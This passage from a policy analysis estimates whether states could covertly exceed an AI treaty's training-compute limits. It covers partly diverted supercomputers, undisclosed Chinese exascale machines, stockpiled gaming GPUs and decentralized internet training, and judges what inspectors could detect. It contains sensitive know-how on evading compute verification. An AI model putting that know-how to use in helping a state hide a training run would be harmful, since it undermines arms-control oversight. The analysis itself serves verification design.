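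At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, or about 325 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 33% of its peak. This is close to Frontier's result for a trillion-parameter model. At that speed, 4,096 chips would finish in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic after allowing for overheads, even with a system that already works. Utilization would average 21% over the 90 days, about half of the 40% assumed in most estimates here.

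Much of the trouble had little to do with AI. Alps serves many groups of scientists, and in the early months their work slowed the storage system that held Apertus's training text, until engineers moved the data to faster disks. A bug in Linux kept crashing nodes. Programmers elsewhere had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. Linux also filled the GPUs' memory with copies of recently used files, which caused jobs to run out of memory and fail.

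Other faults became serious only at scale. One of Nvidia's software libraries sometimes crashed when a job started, which was a nuisance on a few chips but made failure nearly certain on thousands. Mismatched versions of the network software made communication between nodes slow and unstable, and under heavy traffic small control messages got stuck behind large transfers. Even after the team fixed these problems, something failed every few hours, so the team saved a copy of the model every 250 steps and kept spare nodes ready.

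The reinforcement learning that followed ran into similar problems. Copies of one program running on the same node picked connection numbers at random and occasionally chose the same one. Coles and colleagues put the chance of such a collision at about 0.6% in a small job and 78% on 256 nodes.

The core of the project took about eight months, and engineers from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the maker of Alps, helped find the faults. Coles and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose academic supercomputer can train a large model, but only with sustained effort by people who know every layer of the system. A second attempt should be easier because the Swiss team has published its training code and several of the fixes are now part of standard software.

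### All of El Capitan for a year

El Capitan has about three times Frontier's training capacity, and AMD and HPE built both machines, so much of the software written for Frontier should carry over. No one has published a large training run on it. The second formula gives an estimate:

45,000 chips × 981 × 10¹² FLOP/s × utilization × 31.5 × 10⁶ seconds.

| Utilization taken from | Utilization | Whole machine for a year (FLOP) | 10% of the machine for a year (FLOP) | Days for 10% to reach 1e24 |
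|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 22 billion parameters | 38% | 5.3e26 | 5.3e25 | 7 |
| Frontier, one trillion parameters | 32% | 4.4e26 | 4.4e25 | 8 |
| Alps, with overheads | 21% | 3.0e26 | 3.0e25 | 12 |

At Frontier's utilization, El Capitan could complete between 89% and 107% of the reference run in a year. With overheads like those on Alps, it would complete about 60%. The Alps-based estimate is probably the better guide to a first attempt because it draws on a completed run.

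The mixed-precision benchmark gives a partial check. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s, and at that speed it would do 5.3e26 operations in a year, the same as the top row of the table. But that speed is only 39% of the machine's 16-bit peak, whereas Frontier reached about 80% of its own. In training, Frontier's chips delivered less than half of their benchmark speed. If El Capitan's speed fell by the same proportion, its utilization would be 16 to 19%, and it would do between 2.2e26 and 2.6e26 FLOP in a year. GH200 machines don't show this drop, however. JUPITER reached 34% of its peak in the benchmark, and Alps, with the same chips, reached 33% in training. A year of training on El Capitan would therefore amount to between half a reference run and a whole one.

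Ten percent of El Capitan would be 4,500 chips, slightly more than the largest number used for Apertus. In a year they could do at most about a tenth of the reference run. But at the utilizations in the table, they would pass two smaller limits much sooner, that of Scher and colleagues within two weeks and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues within about four months. By the end of the year they would probably have done more computation than GPT-4's training took. Using a fixed share of 10% also avoids the batch problem that a run on the whole machine would face, because the Swiss team has shown that training works on about this many chips.

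### Who would notice

The hardware is easy to reassign. CSCS uses software to divide Alps among scientific communities, and its engineers can move a node from one community to another by relabeling and restarting it. They did this for Apertus when a deadline approached. Diversion is limited mostly by other users' demand for the machine.

On open machines, scientists apply for computing time and committees choose among the proposals. Apertus ran under a CSCS grant with a project number. A government could overrule a committee, but the scientists who lost their hours would know, and many of them work at foreign universities or with foreign colleagues. Users would certainly notice losing a whole machine for a year, but they might be less sure about a loss of 10%, since their access varies anyway. During the Apertus project, for example, a storm interrupted the cooling system, and rival projects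 occupied most of Alps for a time.

Large training runs also disturb people outside the project. When the Apertus team converted its text to tokens, it slowed the shared storage so much that other users temporarily had trouble with their files. Someone also started a large web crawl from the center, for purposes such as checking whether websites still permitted the use of their text. Coles and colleagues recount that outside internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack and raised the alarm. Both incidents were accidents, and CSCS has since changed its procedures, but they suggest that outsiders can sometimes see signs of a project they haven't been told about.

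The manufacturers are also potential witnesses. Outside engineers helped to make training work on both Frontier and Alps. A state that trained in secret on such a machine would have to trust these engineers or do without them. How much this matters depends on the state's own expertise and on timing, because faults that took months to find in 2025 may already have published solutions.

Few of these checks exist at El Capitan. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which uses it mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Its users work for the weapons laboratories and have security clearances, and outside scientists do not compete for its time. People who noticed that part of the machine had been diverted would already be obliged to keep quiet. The weapons program would still object to losing the entire machine for a year, which protects against the largest diversion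 but much less against the loss of a tenth. The machine's size and location are public, but inspectors cannot learn from them what work it is doing, and it is doubtful that a nuclear state would admit inspectors to such a site.

### Government machines built for AI

Until recently, a long training run on a government supercomputer would have been unusual enough to attract attention, but such runs are becoming less unusual because some of the newest machines exist partly to train AI. The clearest example is Lux, which has more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X accelerators, each with about two and a half times the 16-bit speed of an H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The US Energy Department obtained Lux for the Genesis Mission, a federal program that includes training scientific models on government data.

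Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what its roughly 500 nodes could deliver running nonstop, so the plan presumably allows for maintenance. Oak Ridge says about half of the hours will support the Genesis Mission and the rest will go to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). At 40% utilization, the Genesis half alone comes to about 5e25 FLOP a year, fifty times the strictest limit. Finding a language model in training there would not be suspicious in itself, so to detect a violation, an inspector would need to know how large the run was and which party had ordered it.

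South Korea's Hangang, the largest newcomer to the November list, also uses a chip that commercial AI companies buy. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that it scored 0.34 exaflop/s using GH200s, which would take about 8,200 chips at Alps's speed per chip. A treaty that registered current AI accelerators would cover Lux and Hangang from the day their chips left the factory. But Frontier's 37,632 cards date from 2021 and are only slightly faster than an A100 at 16 bits, so a performance threshold set for the newest chips could miss all of them.

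New machines are also arriving slowly. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list are new, the fewest since the ranking began, because AI data centers are taking most of the hardware. Oak Ridge expects its next large machine, Discovery, in 2028. Older supercomputers may therefore stay in service longer than their owners planned, and for some years they will make up a large part of the computing power that governments own directly.

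## China's undisclosed national supercomputers

The TOP500 includes a machine only if its operator runs the benchmark and submits the result. For several years China did not submit results for its fastest machines, and outsiders learned about them mostly from papers by scientists who had used them. The two best known are OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, both reportedly exascale (at least 10¹⁸ 64-bit FLOP/s). Two more large machines became publicly known in 2026, one with GPUs and one without.

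### Why China stopped submitting results

insideHPC's *Trying to Read China’s New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates China's withdrawal to 2017, but that can only be true of its leading machines. Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), from the Swedish trade press, counts 228 Chinese machines on the list of November 2019, more than any other country had. As newer machines elsewhere pushed these off the list, the number fell to 40 in November 2025. It was 18 a year later, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The count is now a poor guide to what China owns. A Chinese ranking of the country's top 100 machines doesn't help much either, because it also leaves out the exascale systems.

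The usual explanation for why Chinese institutions stopped sending data to the TOP500 is fear of American sanctions. *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a 2022 South China Morning Post article, cites a Chinese scientist who blamed worsening relations with the United States. Ling reports in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee professor who co-founded the TOP500, speculated that holding first place might provoke Washington into further restrictions. The evidence for this motive is thin, because the scientist was anonymous and Dongarra was guessing. But the timing fits, since the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on its export blacklist in April 2021, including the national centers in Wuxi and Shenzhen.

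China returned to the TOP500 list in June 2026, when LineShine entered in first place. LineShine uses a Chinese processor, so its owners may have felt that sanctions could harm them less. A China Telecom cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators followed in November, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the top ten, where their reported speeds would place them.

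### The Sunway processor

OceanLight succeeded Sunway TaihuLight, which led the ranking in 2016 and 2017. In slides for the 2021 supercomputing conference SC21, the Sunway team said OceanLight had more than 108,960 nodes with 42 million cores. Each node has one SW26010-Pro processor, whose 390 cores form six groups. Each group has one managing core and 64 smaller cores that do the calculations.

Each of the smaller cores has 256 kilobytes of fast local memory. A conventional CPU automatically manages which data stays in fast memory, but Sunway programmers largely have to do this themselves. They must cut a matrix into small pieces, load each piece into local memory and use it as often as possible before replacing it, which standard AI software does not do for them.

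The processor does 14 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and 55 trillion at 16 bits, so it would take 18 of them to match an H100 at 16 bits. Its main memory holds 96 gigabytes, more than an H100's, but supplies only 307 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the H100's rate. This slows simulations badly, because many of them use each number only once or twice after fetching it, and the chip must do about 46 operations at 64 bits for every byte fetched to stay busy. On HPCG, a benchmark that mainly tests memory, TaihuLight reached 0.3% of its peak and Japan's Fugaku reached 2.8%, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

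Low memory bandwidth is less of a handicap in training, because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. At 16-bit precision, the Sunway chip needs to do about 180 operations per byte read from memory to stay busy. The figure is about 150 for an A100 and 300 for an H100, so the chip's bandwidth relative to its speed is in the same range as that of GPUs developers already use.

### BaGuaLu

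Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other institutions described BaGuaLu, a training system for OceanLight, in *BaGuaLu: Targeting Brain Scale Pretrained Models with over 37 Million Cores* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022). They ran it on 96,000 nodes, almost the whole machine. With a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, it sustained just over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in mixed precision, using 16-bit arithmetic for most of the work and 32-bit where rounding errors would cause problems.

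That is about 19% of the nodes' 16-bit peak, close to the 20% that OpenAI got from V100s with GPT-3. At this speed a year's work comes to

10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 31.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.2e25 FLOP,

or 6% of the reference run, which would take 16 years. Smaller runs are well within reach. OceanLight would pass the 1e24 FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues in 12 days and Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 1e25 in less than four months. It would need about eight months to match the estimated compute of GPT-4.

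The parameter counts make the machine look more capable than it is. BaGuaLu's models are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which large parts of the network consist of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The formula for training compute therefore applies only to the parameters that each token uses. A model with 14.5 trillion parameters that used 1% of them per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus, would need 1.3e25 FLOP, or five months at BaGuaLu's speed. If every token used every parameter, the same training would take 41 years.

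The paper also describes a model with 174 trillion parameters, which the team said the system could train. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 2.8 petabytes of memory, and OceanLight has about nine, according to The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer*. A few training steps are enough to show that a model fits in memory and how fast it runs. To finish training, the team would have had to keep nearly 100,000 nodes working together for months, recover from constant hardware failures, and check that the model was still learning. BaGuaLu did not demonstrate a complete training run for models of these sizes, although the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain-scale AI model* reported that the team had used the machine to train the largest one.

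A later paper, *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), is about MoE training on more than 10,000 GPUs, which suggests that this line of research is no longer tied to the Sunway processor.

### The machines that became public in 2026

LineShine topped the ranking, but the other newcomer has more training capacity. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both machines in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, and they call the second one China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight GPUs each. Each GPU performs 470 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, one and a half times as many as an A100. They do not name the manufacturer, but the GPUs run software compatible with AMD's. With a 64-bit peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, CNIS would probably rank among the ten fastest machines in the world, but it is not listed there.

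LineShine's LX2 processor is a 304-core CPU with built-in circuits for matrix multiplication, which give it a speed of 241 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, about twice that of a V100. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. Programmers must keep moving data between the two, and PyTorch, the standard AI programming library, did this poorly at first. Zhou and colleagues rewrote software to make their largest model run five times faster on LineShine and 2.9 times faster on CNIS.

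| Machine | Processors or GPUs | 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | H100e | Reference runs per year at 40% | Reference runs per year at measured utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 108,960 SW26010-Pro | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6,100 | 0.15 | 0.07 (19%) |
| CNIS | 45,056 GPUs | 1.5 | 21.2 | 21,400 | 0.53 | 0.47 (36%) |
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 11,050 | 0.28 | 0.17 (24%) |

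The last column is only a rough guide for CNIS and LineShine. Zhou and colleagues trained models that predict the forces between atoms, and these models require 32-bit numbers. Language models could use 16-bit numbers, which CNIS can nominally process seven times faster, but its GPUs would then spend more of their time waiting for data. A language model's calculations are more regular, though, which should help. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* gives LineShine a training speed of 1.54 exaflop/s, which is lower than the table implies. At that speed, the machine would complete a tenth of the reference run in a year.

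Neither machine has been shown to train a large model to completion. Zhou and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to fully train any model but their smallest, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They measured their largest over 1,000 updates, a total of about 3e21 FLOP, which takes less than an hour at the 1.0 exaflop/s that CNIS reached. They also had the same batch problem as the Frontier team. With the batch size fixed, using all of each machine instead of an eighth made training only about four times as fast.

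LineShine also uses a lot of electricity for its training capacity. It drew 42 megawatts during the ranking test, while El Capitan, which has four times as many H100e, drew 30. A state with access to good GPUs would have little reason to build such a machine for AI alone. But China's access to them is limited, and it built LineShine without them, reaching about three-quarters of Frontier's training capacity.

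### How good the outside estimates were

Most of what the public knew about these systems before 2026 came through Dongarra. In 2022 he told the South China Morning Post, in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, that he had received no benchmark runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3. By then China had completed a third exascale prototype, built by Sugon. After a visit to Beijing, Dongarra thought all three full machines might already be running. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that China had faster machines than the United States. *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, in Tom's Hardware, traces this judgment to scientific papers.

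He was right that the machines existed, but their speeds are less certain. Elektroniktidningen gives 1.3 exaflop/s for both OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which is probably a little high for OceanLight as a test result. TaihuLight achieved 74% of its theoretical peak in the ranking test and LineShine 80%, so OceanLight's full 108,960 nodes should score between 1.1 and 1.2 exaflop/s. The 1.3 figure may be a theoretical peak that someone repeated as a measurement, since the 96,000 nodes used for BaGuaLu have a peak of 1.35 exaflop/s. Frontier scored 1.21 exaflop/s in mid-2024, so this evidence doesn't establish whether it or OceanLight was faster.

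An error of 10 or 20% hardly matters for a treaty. Not knowing a machine's 16-bit speed matters much more, especially for Tianhe-3, since much less detail about it is public. If Tianhe-3's 64-bit peak is 1.3 exaflop/s and its 16-bit speed is 4 to 14 times higher, as on OceanLight and CNIS, it could have 5,000 to 19,000 H100e.

Some of the mistakes were simpler. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) gets the number of cores wrong in its headline, since the 40,960 processors it reports, with 304 cores each, have 12.45 million in total. It also treats 1.54 exaflop/s as the machine's maximum performance, although the machine's 16-bit peak is seven times higher. Even Dongarra's careful report gives the LX2's fast memory as 32 gigabytes in one place and 64 in another. He says the processor's manufacturer and production process are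 undisclosed, although ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* mentions analysts who attribute the chip to Huawei.

### What a verifier would have known

Users of these systems wanted credit for their work, so the systems were never secret in the way that a covert training project would be. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's best-known award, for a simulation on OceanLight, and Dongarra counts 14 submissions from LineShine related to the 2026 prize. Even so, information about the systems was slow to reach the public. OceanLight was running by March 2021, according to Elektroniktidningen, but a trade analysis reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation credits the 2022 BaGuaLu paper for some details of its design. The Independent notes that the press did not report the BaGuaLu results when the team presented them in April 2022.

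LineShine followed a similar course. Its hardware development began in 2023. In January 2026, *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on plasma simulation, described experiments with LX2 processors on an "LS pilot system". The full machine became public in April and entered the ranking in June. Someone who knew what to look for could have noticed it five months before it was listed, but only because its users had published a paper.

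In May 2026, a verifier who treated the TOP500 as a complete inventory would have missed OceanLight, CNIS and LineShine, which together provide about 38,500 H100e. That is almost enough for the reference run on paper, but at measured utilization the three machines would complete only about 70% of it, even if they could train one model together without losing efficiency. The total excludes Tianhe-3, which the verifier would also have missed. Intelligence agencies may have known much more, but Slashdot's *China Is Getting Secretive About Its Supercomputers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the new secrecy had made it harder for the US government to judge which country was ahead.

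Inspectors allowed into the country could find these machines more easily. OceanLight and LineShine are in national supercomputing centers whose addresses are public, and there were 14 such centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Inspectors could feasibly visit all of them and could not overlook a machine with 90 cabinets. As with El Capitan, though, it would be harder to check what the machine is used for. At the utilization that Zhou and colleagues measured, a training run on CNIS could reach the 1e24 FLOP limit in about a day and a half, and its users would not have to publish anything about the run.

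## Gaming graphics cards

Inspectors could visit every national supercomputing center in China, but not every home with a gaming computer. Gaming graphics cards are sold in ordinary shops and contain tensor cores like those in Nvidia's data-center chips. The most powerful are the RTX 4090, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Review* (2022) priced at $1,599, and its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090. To train AI on these cards, a state could buy them in bulk for a data center or try to pool the ones people already have at home.

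### The RTX 4090 and 5090 against the H100

To multiply matrices, a chip adds up thousands of small products. Training programs usually store the numbers in 16 bits but keep the running total in 32, because a 16-bit total would lose many of the smaller amounts to rounding. Nvidia rates the 4090 at 330 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals and half that, 165 trillion, with 32-bit totals. For the 5090, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives 419 and 210 trillion. Nvidia's official product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and includes the speedup from skipping zeros. It is 16 times the card's speed for 16-bit training with 32-bit totals.

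| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak with 32-bit totals (trillion FLOP/s) | 165 | 210 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 32 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 64 | 128 | 900 |
| Power (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 |
| H100e per card | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Cards for 1e24 FLOP in a year | 480 | 380 | 80 |
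| Cards for the reference run | 240,000 | 189,000 | 40,000 |

In an online debate about MIRI's draft treaty, someone who had worked on it wrote that the gap between an H100 and the top consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold. That is true of everything in the table except the 4090's links, which are 14 times slower than the H100's. But the gap is wider for newer data-center chips. According to slides from Nvidia (2025), data-center chips of the 5090's generation have up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is nine times the 5090's memory and 4.5 times its bandwidth.

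Training in FP8 might narrow the gap, though it is hard to tell by how much. Nvidia's document lists a peak of 661 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s for the 4090 even with 32-bit accumulation, which would be a third of an H100's peak. That figure looks like a mistake, since HMC Tech lists only 419 trillion for the newer and faster 5090.

### Why peak speed flatters a gaming card

The 16-bit peak is the speed of one card working alone, but no gaming card can hold a large model by itself. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fills the memory of 67 RTX 4090s or 50 RTX 5090s, compared with 20 H100s. Each extra card adds another boundary that data must cross during training.

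The links between gaming cards are a bigger problem than memory bandwidth. To stay busy, a 4090 has to do about 160 operations for each byte it reads from memory, a 5090 about 120 and an H100 about 300, so the gaming cards have more memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed. To compare the links, suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and each layer is split over the eight cards in a server. For each token and layer, a 4090 then needs about 5.7 microseconds to calculate at peak speed and 4.5 to swap partial results with the other cards. An H100 needs about 1.0 and 0.3. If the cards cannot calculate while they communicate, the H100's advantage grows from sixfold to eightfold.

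These times also assume that the links run at their full rated speed. A server with eight 4090s has only enough memory for about 12 billion parameters, so one copy of the model would take nine servers, compared with three for H100s. The owner would have to arrange the servers as a pipeline, which would cause idle time, as it did on Frontier. The speed of data transfer between servers depends mostly on the network the owner buys, so gaming cards in a data center can at least use the same network as other chips.

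### Grunewald's study of Chinese stockpiling

The main study of gaming cards as a substitute for restricted chips is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which Erich Grunewald wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Current figures are consistent with this, since a 4090 at its launch price costs $9,600 per H100e, while Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000.

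Grunewald estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. His 2025 estimate is more favorable to gaming cards than the peak speeds above, which already differ by a factor of five to six. By that estimate, 120,000 cards would match 40,000 H100s, but the true number is probably higher, at least for a state using 4090s and 5090s. He based his estimates on published research, interviews with experts on distributed computing and simulations of future purchases rather than a trial on a large cluster.

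He considered the cards adequate for small and moderate-size AI work and thought a determined buyer could also use them for large training runs. Driver software and the shape of the cards make this harder, and Nvidia's license forbids using many of them in data centers, which also limits support and warranty. He expected that overcoming these obstacles would take substantial engineering effort. A gaming card can be very good for running a trained model. Epoch AI estimated that a single 5090 could run models as capable as the best from six to 12 months earlier, although small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

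Grunewald simulated three scenarios up to 2035 to estimate how many cards China could collect. In the first, which he considered likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked, buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke tighter rules. In the second, they spend far more without losing access to the market. He considered this implausible because Washington would react, so it serves as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement reduces legal supplies and buyers turn partly to smuggling. A well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that by roughly a factor of three.

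Grunewald concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with the compute he expected for GPT-5. It would not keep China level with the frontier, and it would probably have a fifth or less of the computing power of the AI chips China makes itself. He therefore expected China's interest in gaming cards to depend mainly on its own chips. If those became plentiful and had good software, China would have little reason to use gaming cards.

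Under a treaty, however, inspectors would presumably track Chinese AI chips as closely as American ones, so a government that wanted to cheat could not simply fall back on domestic supplies. Gaming cards would then be attractive because nobody was counting them, even if they were a poor choice in every other respect.

### Buying cards for a data center

China already has a small industry that adapts gaming cards for servers. Grunewald cites news reports of workshops that replace the memory chips with larger ones or rebuild the cards to fit data centers, and of resellers who stockpile the modified cards. Larger memory is clearly possible, because Nvidia uses the 4090's chip in a data-center card, the L40, which has 48 gigabytes and is about a tenth faster. With 48 gigabytes per card, a copy of the 100-billion-parameter model would need 34 cards instead of 67. The reports make it likely that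 Chinese companies use gaming cards for AI, but they are not evidence of a large training run.

At the launch price, the 240,000 4090s for the reference run would cost $384 million. That is less than the $640 million estimated earlier for enough second-hand A100s, and about a quarter of the price of 40,000 H100s. But buying that many cards would probably push up the price, and the state would also need around 30,000 servers and a network to connect them.

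Electricity would be harder to arrange discreetly. The cards alone would draw 108 megawatts at full power, almost four times as much as the equivalent H100s and two and a half times as much as LineShine during its ranking test. Using newer 5090s instead would require 189,000 cards and slightly more power. A facility of this size would look like a large data center from outside, whatever chips it contained.

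Smaller violations would be much less conspicuous. A state could reach Scher and colleagues' 1e24 FLOP limit in a year with 480 RTX 4090s, which would cost about $770,000 and draw 216 kilowatts. Even at half the assumed utilization, it would need fewer than 1,000 cards. Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s, corresponds to 96 RTX 4090s.

### Training over home internet connections

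Pooling privately owned cards avoids having to buy them and house them in a large building, but the cards then have to communicate over the internet. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a 7.5-billion-parameter model divided over 32 steps. On a 100-megabit connection, the data for one piece of text takes five seconds to move between steps and almost three minutes to pass through the whole model once. The full pass takes 0.18 seconds on a data-center network. Sharing corrections between full copies of a model would be even slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

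Researchers have found ways to send much less data. The largest training run to use mainly consumer cards appears to be Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research carried out in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines, most with consumer GPUs, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens.

The researchers divided the layers into seven stages so that each card had to hold only one. They also designed the model so that the data passed between stages could always be compressed to about a hundredth of its size and then reconstructed exactly. Several cards trained each stage on different text without exchanging corrections after every step, so their copies of the parameters slowly drifted apart. To limit this drift, the cards averaged a small random selection of their parameters from time to time, without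 pausing their calculations. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and training continued throughout.

The final model nearly matched a conventionally trained comparison model. Relative to the peak speed of its hardware, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. That is about 26% utilization, so the reference run would need 370,000 4090s rather than 240,000. A wider model might achieve higher utilization, because computation grows with the square of the model's width, while the data passed between stages grows only in proportion to the width.

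The run was still tiny. It used 3.1e22 FLOP over 40 days, which 23 H100s could have done in the same time at 40% utilization. Pluralis supplied some of the hardware itself, including all the machines for the first and last stages. Contributors needed a 200-megabit connection, more than three times the upload speed that Epoch AI considers typical. Even so, the run used three times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

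### How far internet runs are from the frontier

The largest recorded training run over the internet, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used few if any gaming cards. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, but each was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips that together have the 16-bit speed of about 18 H100s. The method requires every participant to hold a complete copy of the model, which would take 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards. Participants worked alone for 30 training steps at a time, then exchanged model updates compressed to less than a hundredth of their original size.

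| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Reference run divided by | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 1.6e21 | 300,000 | over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 4.9e21 | 100,000 | home GPUs and rented machines |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1e22 | 16,000 | mostly consumer GPUs |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6e22 | 8,000 | up to 112 H100s |
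| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8e23 | 1,000 | groups of at least eight B200s |

The compute estimates for Covenant-72B, Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B use the usual formula, with token counts for the last two from Pluralis' *What is Agora?* The Pluralis-13B run was smaller than the one before it because it was a short test of new software.

The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used for frontier training has grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Runs on gaming cards have grown at least as fast as internet runs overall, since Pluralis-8B used 19 times as much compute as Node0-7.5B had nine months earlier. At that rate, they would pass 1e24 FLOP in about another year. But two runs by one company are a weak basis for a forecast,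 and Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough hardware to reach the frontier this decade.

Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein simulations, is one guide to the possible size of such a project. It reached 2.4e18 FLOP/s during the COVID pandemic, with two million devices by the count in Gensyn's *GPT@home*. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would be enough for a run of about 2e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's. A full year would supply 15% of the reference run's compute. Both figures are generous because they treat every operation as useful for training. Protein simulations also split easily into separate jobs, so volunteers' computers hardly need to communicate.

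More participants also make training less efficient. In one widely used method, each participant trains alone and synchronizes only occasionally. Epoch AI cites results showing that using this method with eight copies of the model instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. If the trend continued to 10,000 copies, it would take six times as much. The 240,000 4090s could hold about 3,600 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, which would take around five times as much. No one has tested the method near that scale.

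### How many cards people own

Nvidia does not publish sales figures for individual gaming cards, so any estimate of the installed base is rough. If manufacturers ship 30 to 40 million desktop graphics cards a year and the last five years' cards still work, owners have 150 to 200 million of them, including some previously used to mine cryptocurrency. Most are much slower than a 4090. If the average card is about as fast as an RTX 2080 Super from 2019, which does 45 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, the total is 7 to 9 million H100e.

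That is more than 20 times the surviving V100s and A100s on the five-year assumption. The reference run would need only about half a percent of it, but that is still almost 900,000 cards, many with just 8 gigabytes of memory. A state would do better to look for the fastest cards. If one card in a hundred is a 4090 or 5090, there are 1.5 to 2 million of them in the world, and the reference run would need between a tenth and a sixth of them. Few countries are likely to have that many. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the world would still have enough cards, and the constraint would be bringing them together.

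An owner would also notice a gaming card being used for training, because it would run hot and loud for months, use as much power as a small heater, and take up much of the home's internet connection. Volunteers might accept this for a public project like Pluralis-8B, whose organizers published its progress on a website, but a government could not ask hundreds of thousands of people to take part in a secret project.

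### Phones and ordinary computers

The same objection applies more strongly to phones and laptops. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, and it concentrates on specialized AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the proposal's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the phones and computers in the world today. The estimate assumes that someone has solved the technical problems of linking so many devices and offsets the resulting losses by using more devices.

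The estimate looks cautious compared with Folding@home. At the average speed of Folding@home volunteers' devices, the reference run would need about 13 million devices. If people use around seven billion phones and computers, that is 0.2% of them. Much of the difference between this figure and the estimate may come from slow connections and from phones that cannot run at full speed for months. A current frontier model could also need far more than 5e26 FLOP.

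Astral Codex Ten argues that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers, but could not do so secretly. This seems right, and would probably hold for a much smaller share, since tens of millions of owners or their internet providers could notice. The argument does not cover gaming cards that a state buys new and keeps in its own buildings, because no private owner would need to know about them. For the price of one H100, a state could buy 25 RTX 4090s with four times the H100's peak speed combined.

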